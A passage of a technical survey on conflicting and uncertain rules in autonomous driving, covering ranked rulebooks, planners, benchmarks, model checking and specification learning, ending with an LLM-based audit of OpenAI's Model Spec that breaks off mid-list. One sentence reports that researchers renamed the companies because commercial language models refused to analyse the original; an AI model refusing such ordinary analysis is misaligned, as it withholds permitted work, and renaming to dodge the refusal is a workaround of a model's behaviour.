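The danger is clearer once a collision rule joins the other two. If the rules rank collisions first, failed trips second and time over the line last, the options are:

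| Option | Collisions | Failed trips | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap, then cross | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Never pull out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out into oncoming traffic | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The lexicographic order ranks the options as listed, so the car waits for a gap and stays put if none comes. A weighted sum gives the same ranking if a collision has weight 3, because pulling out into traffic then totals 3 + 4 = 7 and never pulling out totals 6. But if the obstacle is shorter and takes only one second to pass, pulling out into traffic totals 3 + 1 = 4, so when no gap comes, the weighted sum ranks the collision above never pulling out. Nobody would knowingly give a collision such a low weight, but this kind of mistake is harder to spot in a specification with dozens of rules.

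### Minimum-violation planning

Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) provide an early example of minimum-violation planning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) traces ranked traffic rules back to work on "least violating" control.

1. Sample positions that the car could reach, and link two positions if the car can drive from one to the other.
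2. For each link, record how many seconds the car would spend breaking each rule.
3. Search for a path to the destination. At each position, keep the path with the lowest total so far, comparing totals lexicographically.
4. Add more samples and repeat while there is time.

Step 3 works because seconds add up along a path, whereas robustness depends on the worst moment. Suppose one path to a junction strays 0.5 metres over the line and takes 30 seconds, and another strays 1 metre and takes 20 seconds. Staying within the line ranks above travel time, so the search keeps the first path and discards the second. If the road beyond the junction then forces the car 1.2 metres over the line, both paths end with the same violation, and the discarded one would have been 10 seconds faster. Halder and colleagues therefore consider such searches unsuitable for STL robustness.

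A common alternative is to minimise the violation of the top rule, hold it at that value while minimising the violation of the second rule, and so on down the list. This takes one optimisation per rule, and each has more constraints than the last. Halder and colleagues reduce the whole list to a single optimisation by sorting violations into a few intervals. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and its rules rank collisions first, progress second and staying in the lane third. The costs of five paths are:

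| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lost progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane. The number of intervals determines the weights, so they need no tuning. The two lower rules together add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. This only works because each cost has finitely many values. With continuous costs, in general no single score reproduces a lexicographic order.

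The planner searches for a path with a low score by making many random changes to a planned sequence of steering and acceleration commands and simulating the results. It shifts the plan towards the changes that scored well, then repeats this with smaller changes. It can't guarantee the best path, because it tries only finitely many. Halder and colleagues intend the planner as a last resort, for when an ordinary planner and a repair step have failed to find a path that obeys every rule. They also recommend that a safety operator or automated verifier approve the manoeuvre, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if the operator or verifier refuses.

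In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues used model checking to verify that an agent designed to choose the least unethical plan available always does so, according to its own beliefs and a given ethical policy. The proof doesn't establish that those beliefs are true, so an agent that wrongly believes the oncoming lane is clear can still pass verification.

### Ranked rules in real time

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans the next three seconds of driving and replans ten times a second. Its nine families of rules fall into four tiers, and it multiplies squared violations by 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

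These weights bias the car towards breaking less important rules, but they don't guarantee that it will. Squaring a small violation makes its penalty very small. In a single time step, violating the road-edge rule by one millimetre adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.001² = 100. Braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfort limit adds the same penalty, so the controller may violate a safety rule slightly to make the ride smoother.

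Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. On 16 safety and traffic rules, it scored 93.6% for compliance, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving and 91.8% and 91.5% for two other planners. All four scores are inflated because moments when a rule doesn't apply count as compliance, so the differences between them are more informative than the scores themselves.

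To find out whether the ranking mattered, they gave all four tiers the same weight. The gap between the controller and the human recording grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to the level of the safety tier increased it to 1.03 points, so making every penalty severe didn't help. The ranking seems to account for the improvement, though the effect is small. Some results were also worse than the average, with compliance 2.9 points below the human recording on avoiding surfaces that cars can't drive on and 2.3 points below on the speed limit.

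The controller usually produced a plan within the tenth of a second available. With a limit of 90 milliseconds of computation per plan, the median time was about 28 milliseconds and the longest was 104. The tests ran on a workstation, and the simulator supplied the exact positions of all the other vehicles.

### The ScenicRules benchmark

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests driving software against ranked rules. They collected 19 rules from earlier work and wrote a program for each that returns a violation score. For example, the speed-limit score is the square of the largest excess over the limit. The score for leaving the road is the area of the car that is off the road plus the square of the car's distance from the road. They included the distance because the area stops growing once the whole car has left the road.

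There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules if some pairs may remain unranked. Chang and colleagues make the task manageable by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups:

1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. road compliance
3. rules that enhance safety
4. rules that make the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures.

Progress and passenger comfort come below these five. This order is a baseline that users can change. The paper suggests that progress could rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

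They checked the baseline against human judgment using an existing dataset in which people compared pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The dataset has no suitable data on progress or comfort, so they left out those two groups. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference for 80.9% of the pairs. Three earlier models, trained on this dataset, scored between 78.4% and 82.3%. The rulebook did fairly well, given that the median annotator agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time.

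The exact wording of a rule also affected the results. By default, a car violates the correct-side rule if any part of it is on the wrong side of the road. When Chang and colleagues counted only the centre of the car, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs, and agreement fell to 78.95%.

The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios, all with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well. Chang and colleagues selected them from thousands of combinations of positions and manoeuvres, so that every combination they left out differs in at most two features from one they kept. They added 27 near-accident scenarios by using a language model to translate collision reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles into Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. Most translations needed only minor corrections by hand.

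Each scenario leaves some details open, such as the speeds of the vehicles. A search program tried 30 settings per scenario, using the results of earlier runs to look for settings that led to worse results. Chang and colleagues tested two driving agents this way: a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) that comes with the MetaDrive simulator.

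They give each run an error value. Each violated rule adds 2ᵐ to the total, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. They then scale the total so that breaking every rule gives an error of 1.

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | trained | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
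| Common, with a pedestrian | trained | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | trained | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | trained | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The near-accident results are a good argument for ranking rules. An ordinary check would fail both agents in nearly every run, so an engineer would have little reason to prefer either. Judged by error values, the rule-based planner did much worse in the near-accident scenarios, although it did slightly better in the common ones. The same scene can also produce very different failures. In one, a car crossing a junction hit a vehicle turning across its path. With other settings, it swerved to avoid the vehicle and ended up off the road and on the wrong side.

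These percentages don't estimate how often the agents would break rules in ordinary traffic, because the search program was looking for failures. The error value also ignores the size of each violation, even though the benchmark measures it, so slightly breaching a clearance limit counts as much as ignoring it. Chang and colleagues also don't calculate the lowest error value that any driver could have achieved in each scene. The benchmark can therefore show that one agent broke more important rules than another, but not that either broke as few as possible.

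### Trade-offs before anyone has chosen an order

Before choosing a ranking, engineers can use multi-objective probabilistic model checking to see how much favouring one requirement would reduce the probability of meeting the others. The model is a transition system in which a controller chooses actions and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. For any controller, the checker can calculate the probability that each requirement holds. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller does better on one requirement without doing worse on another. The Pareto set contains the combinations of probabilities that Pareto-optimal controllers achieve.

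Suppose the stalled car drives off within ten minutes with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. The driverless car has three plans:

| Plan | Probability of never crossing | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0 | 1 |
| Wait ten minutes, then cross if still blocked | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wait ten minutes, then give up if still blocked | 1 | 0.3 |

Of the three plans, only crossing at once isn't Pareto-optimal, because waiting first gives the same chance of arriving and a better chance of never crossing. The controller could also toss a fair coin to choose between the other two plans, which gives each requirement a probability of 0.65. Changing the coin's bias gives every point on the straight line between the two plans, and this line is the Pareto set. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.3, because both requirements hold only if the stalled car drives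 off. A checker can therefore report that some controller meets each requirement with probability at least 0.6, but none meets each with probability at least 0.7.

A lexicographic order selects one extreme of the trade-off between the two requirements. If arriving ranks first, the car waits and then crosses the line. If the line rule ranks first, the car gives up after ten minutes, and its chance of arriving falls from 1 to 0.3. That figure would help a regulator choose between the two orders.

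A weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises here. Few regulators would license a car that chooses between plans at random, so suppose it must pick a single plan. Suppose also that it can turn into a side street at the start, with a 0.5 chance of never crossing a line and a 0.6 chance of arriving. No other plan beats this one on both requirements. But if the weights add up to 1, the side street scores at most 0.6, while the better of the two waiting plans always scores at least 0.65, so no choice of weights selects the side street.

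*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) applies Pareto-optimality to the other road users. An ordinary check has to allow for an endless stream of traffic. The paper instead gives the environment several yes-or-no objectives, such as letting cars cross a junction without accidents, and checks the car only against behaviour that is Pareto-optimal for those objectives. If letting a waiting car through is one of the objectives and doesn't interfere with the others, the check excludes the endless stream. This is a more natural assumption than "gaps occur again and again", but it requires engineers to know what other drivers want.

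### Disagreement about the order

People can dispute a ranking as easily as a rule. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Their own baseline order puts staying on the correct side above comfort.

Some rankings also have unpleasant consequences. Censi and colleagues give an example that ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. Faced with an obstacle in its lane and a vehicle in the oncoming lane, the car hits the obstacle. That choice seems reasonable, but a strict order of this kind would also accept a severe collision caused by another driver rather than a slight one for which the car is at fault. Such an order might serve the manufacturer's legal interests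 better than the other driver's safety.

Censi and colleagues reply that the priorities should ideally come from national regulations, after public debate. The public can at least debate a short list of ranked rules, unlike a table of weights inside a planner. (Developers of language models also rank instructions by who gave them, and that order is just as open to dispute.) As with Kato's four operators, an engineer can compare the outcomes under every proposed order to see whether the dispute affects the decision.

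Perhaps no single order is right in every situation. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate order for each scenario in the human dataset, agreement rose from about 81% to 86%. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the baseline order the car should swerve away, but most people preferred it to keep its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The increase is hard to interpret, because there were 24 possible orders per scenario and Chang and colleagues don't describe testing the chosen ones on new data. Choosing orders by situation also requires somebody to list the situations, which is work a ranking was supposed to save.

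### Rules without a ranking

Some people may refuse to say whether the gap rule or the line rule matters more. Rulebooks allow this, which Censi and colleagues consider a strength, since a specification should leave open whatever its authors don't care about. A checker can handle unranked rules by accepting every path that no other available path beats. Of the four paths around the obstacle, it would accept b and c. It would reject a, and also d, because c beats d.

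A planner still has to pick one path. In the process that Censi and colleagues describe for nuTonomy, developers resolve the remaining ambiguities until every rule is ranked in a single order. This is fine if the regulator would accept either order, but if it left two rules unranked because the question was too contentious, the developers have now decided it, and the public may never learn how. Manas and colleagues mention a version of the rulebook that sorts rules into ranked classes so that every two rules are comparable, but someone still has to assign each rule to a class.

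### Tiny violations of important rules

A lexicographic order can let a trivial difference on an important rule outweigh a large difference on a lesser one. Halder and colleagues give the example of one plan with costs 3.005 and 100, and another with costs 3.006 and 2. The order ranks the first plan higher because its cost on the first rule is 0.001 lower, although its cost on the second rule is fifty times higher.

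The same problem arises with risk. Suppose the top rule measures the probability of a collision, and crossing after a gap raises that probability by one in a billion compared with waiting. The car then waits forever, however important the trip is.

Halder and colleagues address this by sorting costs into intervals, which their scoring method requires anyway. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same interval, the two plans tie on the first rule, and the second rule decides. For a speed limit, an engineer might treat exceeding it by 0.5 km/h the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, but treat 10 km/h as much worse. Halder and colleagues tested the intervals on 10,000 random problems with eight ranked rules, and found that adding intervals brought the results closer to those of the exact order. But finer intervals bring back the sensitivity to small differences, so an engineer has to decide how much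 precision each rule needs.

Intervals don't remove the problem entirely. Two nearly equal costs can still fall on either side of a boundary, and the first interval in this scheme contains only zero. If the line rule ranks first, a plan that overlaps the line by a millimetre therefore loses to one that never touches it, whatever their other costs. An engineer can fix this by writing a tolerance into the rule, so that a millimetre doesn't count as a violation. For a rule about collision risk, the engineer has to state how much risk is acceptable.

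Hajieghrary and colleagues' squared penalties avoid sharp boundaries and barely penalise tiny violations, but a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can outweigh the penalty for a substantial violation of a safety rule. An engineer who needs to guarantee that this never happens should rank the requirements in a strict order and set the tolerances carefully.

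## Treating the specification as uncertain

An engineer can rank rules only after finding out what they require. For example, if the car can pass the stalled vehicle with only two wheels over the line, R1 (never cross) and R2 (eventually arrive) conflict on one reading of "cross" but not on the other. On the view in this section, many apparent conflicts, like this one, arise because nobody knows what the authors wanted. The checker should then keep the question open until someone finds the answer. It can give some facts the value "unknown" or carry several candidate specifications.

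### Checking a model with gaps

In a partial model, each fact is true, false or unknown in each state. Bruns and Godefroid introduced these models in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*. "Unknown" follows the same rules as "maybe" in the three-valued logic for merging descriptions.

In *Generalized Model Checking*, Bruns and Godefroid show that a formula can be evaluated with two ordinary checks, one by the pessimist and one by the optimist from their reduction to experts. The pessimist accepts neither an unknown fact nor its negation, while the optimist accepts both. The formula is true if it passes the pessimist's check, false if it fails the optimist's check, and unknown otherwise.

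If the car passes with two wheels over the line, *cross* is unknown in s1, and the checks give these results:

| Claim | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can arrive: EF *arrived* | holds | holds | true |
| The car arrives, whatever it does: AF *arrived* | fails | fails | false |
| The car can arrive without crossing: E[¬*cross* U *arrived*] | fails | holds | unknown |

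Bruns and Godefroid prove that an answer of true or false stays the same however the gaps are later filled, so only the third answer needs a ruling on what "cross" means.

The procedure sometimes returns "unknown" when it doesn't need to. Suppose the car is slow in s1, and a rule requires the car to be "crossing and slow, or not crossing and slow". Both halves are unknown, so the whole rule is unknown, although the car obeys it on either reading. An equivalent wording, "if crossing, then slow, and if not crossing, then slow", evaluates to true. Bruns and Godefroid therefore define a thorough semantics, which gives "unknown" only if one way of completing the model satisfies the formula and another violates it. Checking a formula under this semantics can take far more computation.

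Even the thorough semantics treats each gap as a separate question. Suppose the car passes a second stalled vehicle on the way home, again with two wheels over the line. "Either both manoeuvres count as crossing or neither does" is true on both readings of the code, but the thorough semantics returns "unknown" because it allows completions in which only one of them counts. When a single question accounts for several gaps, writing a specification for each reading and checking them separately is better. However, the number of specifications doubles with each independent yes-or-no question, so ten questions would produce 1,024.

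### Unknown or disputed

How an engineer should respond to an "unknown" depends on what is missing. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* gives the example of monitoring a reactor. "The reactor will cool down at some point" is unknown until it happens, so the engineer can wait. But monitoring can only refute "The reactor will always stay cool", never confirm it.

Sometimes a designer has left a fact open. In a small example in *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (2017), the checker returns "maybe" because the answer depends on one fact in two uncertain states, so the designer knows exactly what to settle. In other cases the requirement is clear but the surroundings are uncertain. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) plan for a robot that has to visit region 1 and then region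 2 but has only probabilities for where they are. The robot can resolve this uncertainty by observing its surroundings, but a car can't learn what "cross" means by observing the road.

If the city permits crossing and the county forbids it, no information is missing. The two authorities need to negotiate, or someone has to decide which of them prevails. A tool that prints "maybe" both for conflicts like this and for missing information may lead the engineer to look for a fact that doesn't exist, or to start a negotiation when a phone call would settle the question.

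### Learning the probabilities from demonstrations

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) represents a specification as a probability distribution over a finite set of LTL formulas, where each formula's probability is the chance that it is the true specification. Unlike the value "unknown", this distribution can show that one reading is much more likely than another.

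*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step method for getting these probabilities by watching people do the task.

1. Restrict the candidates to formulas made of three kinds of clause: something always holds, a subtask eventually gets done, or one subtask comes before another.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability. Each possible "always" or "eventually" clause is included with probability 0.8, and the orderings are drawn at random.
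3. Score each candidate against the demonstrations. One that satisfies a formula with N clauses contributes a factor proportional to 2ᴺ, and one that violates the formula contributes a very small factor.
4. Draw 10,000 formulas by a sampling method that favours high scores. The share of draws that produce a formula is its estimated probability.

The factor 2ᴺ favours strict formulas. If the true rule were loose, it would be a coincidence for every demonstration to satisfy a stricter one.

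This reasoning can mislead when the demonstrations never test a rule. If ten recorded drives all stay on the right side of the line, they multiply the odds in favour of adding "never cross" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if none of the drivers met a stalled car, the learned specification would contain a conflict between R1 and R2 that no driver endorsed. This is a good argument for treating some conflicts as ignorance of the right specification. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robots that learn what people value, by having the robot ask about features that the demonstrations left underspecified.

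People can also follow an order by habit. In a test with 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, the most likely formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but only four demonstrations departed from that order. This extra requirement does little harm, but an unnecessary prohibition can leave a car stuck.

Two other methods estimate specifications from behaviour. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a method for learning rewards to compute the probability of a specification. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty recordings. Its method groups each recorded run with runs that differ from it in a few readings, and requires the learned formula to fit at least one run in each group.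 The paper reports learning formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods do. However, the method may treat a real crossing of the line as a recording error, since a drive that crosses for a single step may differ in only one reading from a drive that never crosses.

Candidates can also come from ambiguous grammar in an instruction. "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" doesn't make clear whether the robot must avoid A on its way to B. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, keep both readings, with scores of 0.68 for avoiding A only on the way to C and 0.32 for avoiding it throughout. They propose showing the user a trajectory for each reading. In an encouraging but very small test of 12 sentences, their method found every reading they had identified by hand.

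The scores come from the parser's preferences, so they are weak evidence of what the user meant. This may not matter here, because a robot that avoids A throughout satisfies both readings. The user has to choose between them only if avoiding A is impossible or impractical.

### Four criteria for choosing behaviour

Sometimes no behaviour satisfies every candidate. Suppose an engineer has three for the car behind the stalled vehicle:

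- never cross the line, G ¬*cross*, with probability 0.40
- eventually arrive, F *arrived*, with probability 0.35
- eventually leave the blocked lane, F ¬*blocked*, with probability 0.25.

Waiting forever satisfies only the first. Pulling out (and so crossing the line) satisfies the other two.

Shah and colleagues propose four criteria that each score a behaviour +1 for every formula it satisfies and −1 for every formula it violates. The criteria differ in which formulas they count and how they weight them.

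- *Most likely* counts only the most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage* counts every formula equally.
- *Minimum regret* multiplies each +1 or −1 by the formula's probability.
- *Chance constrained* does the same, but keeps only the most probable formulas, adding them until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. Here δ is the maximum acceptable probability of failure.

| Criterion | Waiting | Crossing | Choice |
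|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | −1 | wait |
| Maximum coverage | −1 | 1 | cross |
| Minimum regret | −0.20 | 0.20 | cross |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | wait |

Minimum regret picks the behaviour with the best chance of satisfying the true specification, which here is crossing, at 0.60 against 0.40 for waiting. The last row is odd because, with δ at 0.3, the planner drops the third formula and waits, although waiting has a 0.60 chance of being wrong. δ limits only the probability of the formulas that the planner drops, so it limits the risk of failure only if the car can satisfy all the remaining formulas.

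Every criterion except minimum regret also depends on how finely the engineer divides the candidates. Suppose the engineer splits "never cross" into three versions, which count a crossing from one wheel, two wheels or the whole car, with probabilities 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. If pulling out takes the whole car over the line, it violates all three. The most-likely-formula criterion now chooses crossing, because "eventually arrive" has become the most likely formula. The chance-constrained criterion also switches to crossing, because it keeps both formulas that crossing satisfies but only one version of "never cross". Maximum coverage now chooses waiting, which satisfies three formulas, while crossing satisfies two. Minimum regret gives the same answer as before, which is a good reason to prefer it.

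None of the four measures how bad a mistake would be. If crossing wrongly is twice as bad as waiting wrongly, the expected loss is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 for crossing and 0.60 for waiting, so the car should wait. An engineer therefore still needs violation measures like those in rulebooks.

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that sets a table with eight pieces, three of which it must stack in a fixed order. They used a distribution learned from 30 demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true specification was only the fourth most likely. They also ran 20,000 simulated trials for each criterion:

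| Criterion | Formulas counted | Trials with a violation | Different placement orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the stacking constraints, so a planner that used only that formula violated the true specification about half the time. Adding two more formulas removed nearly all the violations, even though none of the three was the true specification. The main drawback of the more cautious planners was less variety in how they set the table. Hedging had little downside here because a robot that stacks the plates in the right order satisfies both the strict and the loose formulas. The experiment is weaker evidence about cases like the stalled car, where satisfying one candidate means violating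 another.

### Asking before acting

In the stalled-car example, the answer to "may the car cross the line?" would distinguish the first candidate from the other two. A reliable answer would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 0.60 to 1, so the question is worth asking when someone can reply in time.

*MIGU* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, compares the value of acting at once with the value of asking one yes-or-no question. It first discards unlikely interpretations, keeping the smallest set with a total probability of at least 90%. It then values acting by the probability of the most likely interpretation. For the stalled car, that value would be 0.40, but crossing has a 0.60 chance of being right, so a car using this rule might ask too often.

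In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot asks about a person's goal when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, exceeds the penalty for interrupting. Entropy is high when several goals have similar probabilities, even if the same action would serve them all. If the stalled car drives off, the driverless car can satisfy all three candidates by driving on, but it is still just as uncertain about them. Under a better rule, the car would ask only when the answer could change what it does.

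*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to learn a formula from someone who can't write one. The program chooses example runs that some of the remaining candidate formulas accept and others reject, and the user judges whether each run is acceptable. In an example with a delivery robot, the program needed 16 judgments with a hint in ordinary language and 20 without.

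### When the distribution contains a dispute

These methods assume that there is a true specification to find. Critics can object that a probability distribution treats a dispute over values as missing information. Shah and colleagues are open to this objection because they use the same kind of distribution for a learner who can't tell whether an order was a coincidence and for two culinary experts with strong, opposing opinions. In the second case, it's unclear what a probability of 0.6 for one expert's formula would mean, since neither expert is unsure who is right.

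Learning from people who disagree makes this worse. Suppose that in 100 recorded drives past stalled cars, 60 drivers cross and 40 wait until the recording ends, and the engineer labels every drive acceptable. Shah, Kamath and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation of a rule cancels the contribution of four demonstrations that satisfy it. "Never cross" has 60 violations and "eventually arrive" has 40, so the learner would almost certainly drop both rules. It would then assign high probability to a specification that permits either behaviour, although each group may object to what the other does.

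Shah and colleagues partly answer this by recommending maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. But maximum coverage amounts to a vote among formulas, and someone who submits more formulas doesn't necessarily have more authority. The vote can also end in a tie if the city and the county submit one formula each.

A better reply is to keep a separate distribution for each party. Suppose crossing has a 0.9 chance of satisfying the city's rules and a 0.2 chance of satisfying the county's, while squeezing past with two wheels over the line has chances of 0.6 and 0.5. Both options average 0.55, but the separate figures show that crossing would probably satisfy the city's rules and break the county's. Asking each authority what it means by "cross" would make the figures more accurate. If the chances for crossing became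 1 for the city and 0 for the county, asking more about meaning would not help, and the car's makers would have to find out whose rule takes priority.

Even when the authorities disagree about solid lines, the car might be uncertain only about a fact. If the road is near the city boundary and the car's map gives a 0.7 chance that it is in the city, that figure is an ordinary probability. With a better map, the car could determine which rule applies, even if the authorities still disagreed.

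## Auditing natural-language rules with a language model

Every method described so far checks formulas, so someone has to translate the requirements first. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that for some documents this translation loses too much. They study model specifications, in which AI companies set out how their language models should behave. These documents depend on defaults, exceptions, and words such as "may" and "should", and Xie and colleagues think formal languages lose the nuances of these. They would leave the rules in English and have a language model look for conflicts.

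Suppose a traffic code contains the rule "a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle". LTL formulas describe runs, and a car complies with this rule whether it crosses or waits. A program that translates the sentence in isolation can turn it into "true", which has no effect, or into "the car crosses", which turns a permission into a duty. A careful engineer would instead write an exception into the rule against crossing, which requires reading the two rules together.

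### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

Xie and colleagues tested their tool, VeriSpec, on the document that OpenAI publishes for its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns a level of authority to each of its own sections and to each message in a conversation. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

1. *Root*: rules that no message can override, mostly prohibitions, such as those on helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
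2. *System*: rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, and that developers and users can't override.
3. *Developer*: instructions from the people who build applications on the model, and a few defaults.
4. *User*: requests from the person using the model, and defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

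Under the Model Spec's "chain of command", when instructions from two levels conflict, the model should follow the higher one. The ranked groups of traffic rules in ScenicRules work the same way. Within a level, a later message supersedes an earlier one, but this rule can't resolve a conflict between two passages of the Model Spec itself, since neither is a later message. For conflicts at the root level, the October 2025 edition has a separate rule that the model should default to inaction.

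VeriSpec therefore looks only for conflicts between rules at the same level. OpenAI would presumably want to know about these conflicts, since it says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims for rules that are fully consistent with one another.

### From 405 rules to 13 reports

Xie and colleagues used the 18 August 2026 edition. They first replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones, because commercial language models often refused to analyse the original in depth.

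The first stage splits the document into rules. OpenAI's text contains 279 short codes, most of which mark individual principles. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added 126 codes for principles that had none. It then turned each of the 405 principles into a rule with a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do), both written in English. Each rule keeps its authority level and its context (the examples, definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its interpretation).

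The second stage was to choose which rules to compare, since most of the more than 80,000 possible pairs concern unrelated behaviour. Language-model agents sorted the rules into 45 topics, such as when to ask a clarifying question. A program grouped rules with the same topic and authority level, then merged small groups that shared rules or had other links, such as cross-references. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules each.

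In the third stage, Claude Opus 5 reads each group and reports conflicts. For every report, it has to supply

- a witness situation, meaning a concrete case in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response can satisfy both rules
- an argument that the context doesn't resolve the clash.

These correspond to Xie and colleagues' definition of an inconsistency. With C for the combined context of rules i and j, the rules are inconsistent if they have the same authority level and

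∃s: Preᵢ(s, C) ∧ Preⱼ(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Postᵢ(s, C), Postⱼ(s, C)).

In words, some feasible situation s meets both preconditions, and no behaviour in s satisfies both postconditions. The witness serves a similar purpose to a boundary condition, but it describes one case in English. UNSAT here stands for a language model's judgment instead of the usual solver's verdict, and the model produces no certificate for another program to check.

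Xie and colleagues ran this stage five times on each group. The 160 runs gave 17 reports, or 13 after merging duplicates. Two reviewers examined each report separately, discussed any disagreements, and accepted five. For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran five simpler methods with the same model:

| Method | Reports | Valid | Precision | Cost per valid conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent reads the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | – |
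| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Sections of the original text, three-part evidence required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules grouped by section, three-part evidence required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, free-text explanation only | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $11.12 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model had to supply the three-part evidence. Without that requirement, it made 218 invalid reports. In most of these, an exception, an example, the chain of command or a response compatible with both rules resolved the supposed conflict. The cost figures understate the benefit of the requirement because they leave out the reviewers' time. If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on a report, they need about 110 hours in total for 221 reports and 6.5 hours for 13.

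The grouping also seems to matter. The two methods that worked section by section found only one of the five valid conflicts, the one whose two rules are in the same section. With numbers this small, though, a difference between five and three could easily come from luck.

### The five conflicts

The first conflict is between system-level rules and the other four are between user-level rules.

| Case | Witness situation | One rule | The other rule |
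|---|---|---|---|
| Legal omission | A local law requires the model to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission | Operate within applicable law | Tell the user about content omitted for legal reasons |
| Faulty code | A user wants explanatory comments added to code that has a syntax error, and wants only the code back | Don't change what the user didn't ask to change | Code for functional use should typically run without syntax errors |
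| Translation | A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to read | Transform text for programs without comment | Point out false premises in a request |
| Fiction | A user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal | On questions about fundamental human rights violations, state clearly that they are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view |
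| Reassurance | A user describes putting her child at risk and asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom" | The model may be polite to avoid worsening self-image concerns | Don't flatter the user |

The legal case is the strongest because both rules are binding, neither developers nor users can override them, and no response can satisfy both if such a law exists.

The next three cases depend on how one reads a few words. In the code case, the rule about syntax errors contains "typically", so returning the user's faulty code unchanged may be an exception the rule allows. In the fiction case, a request for a monologue may not be a "question" about human rights violations.

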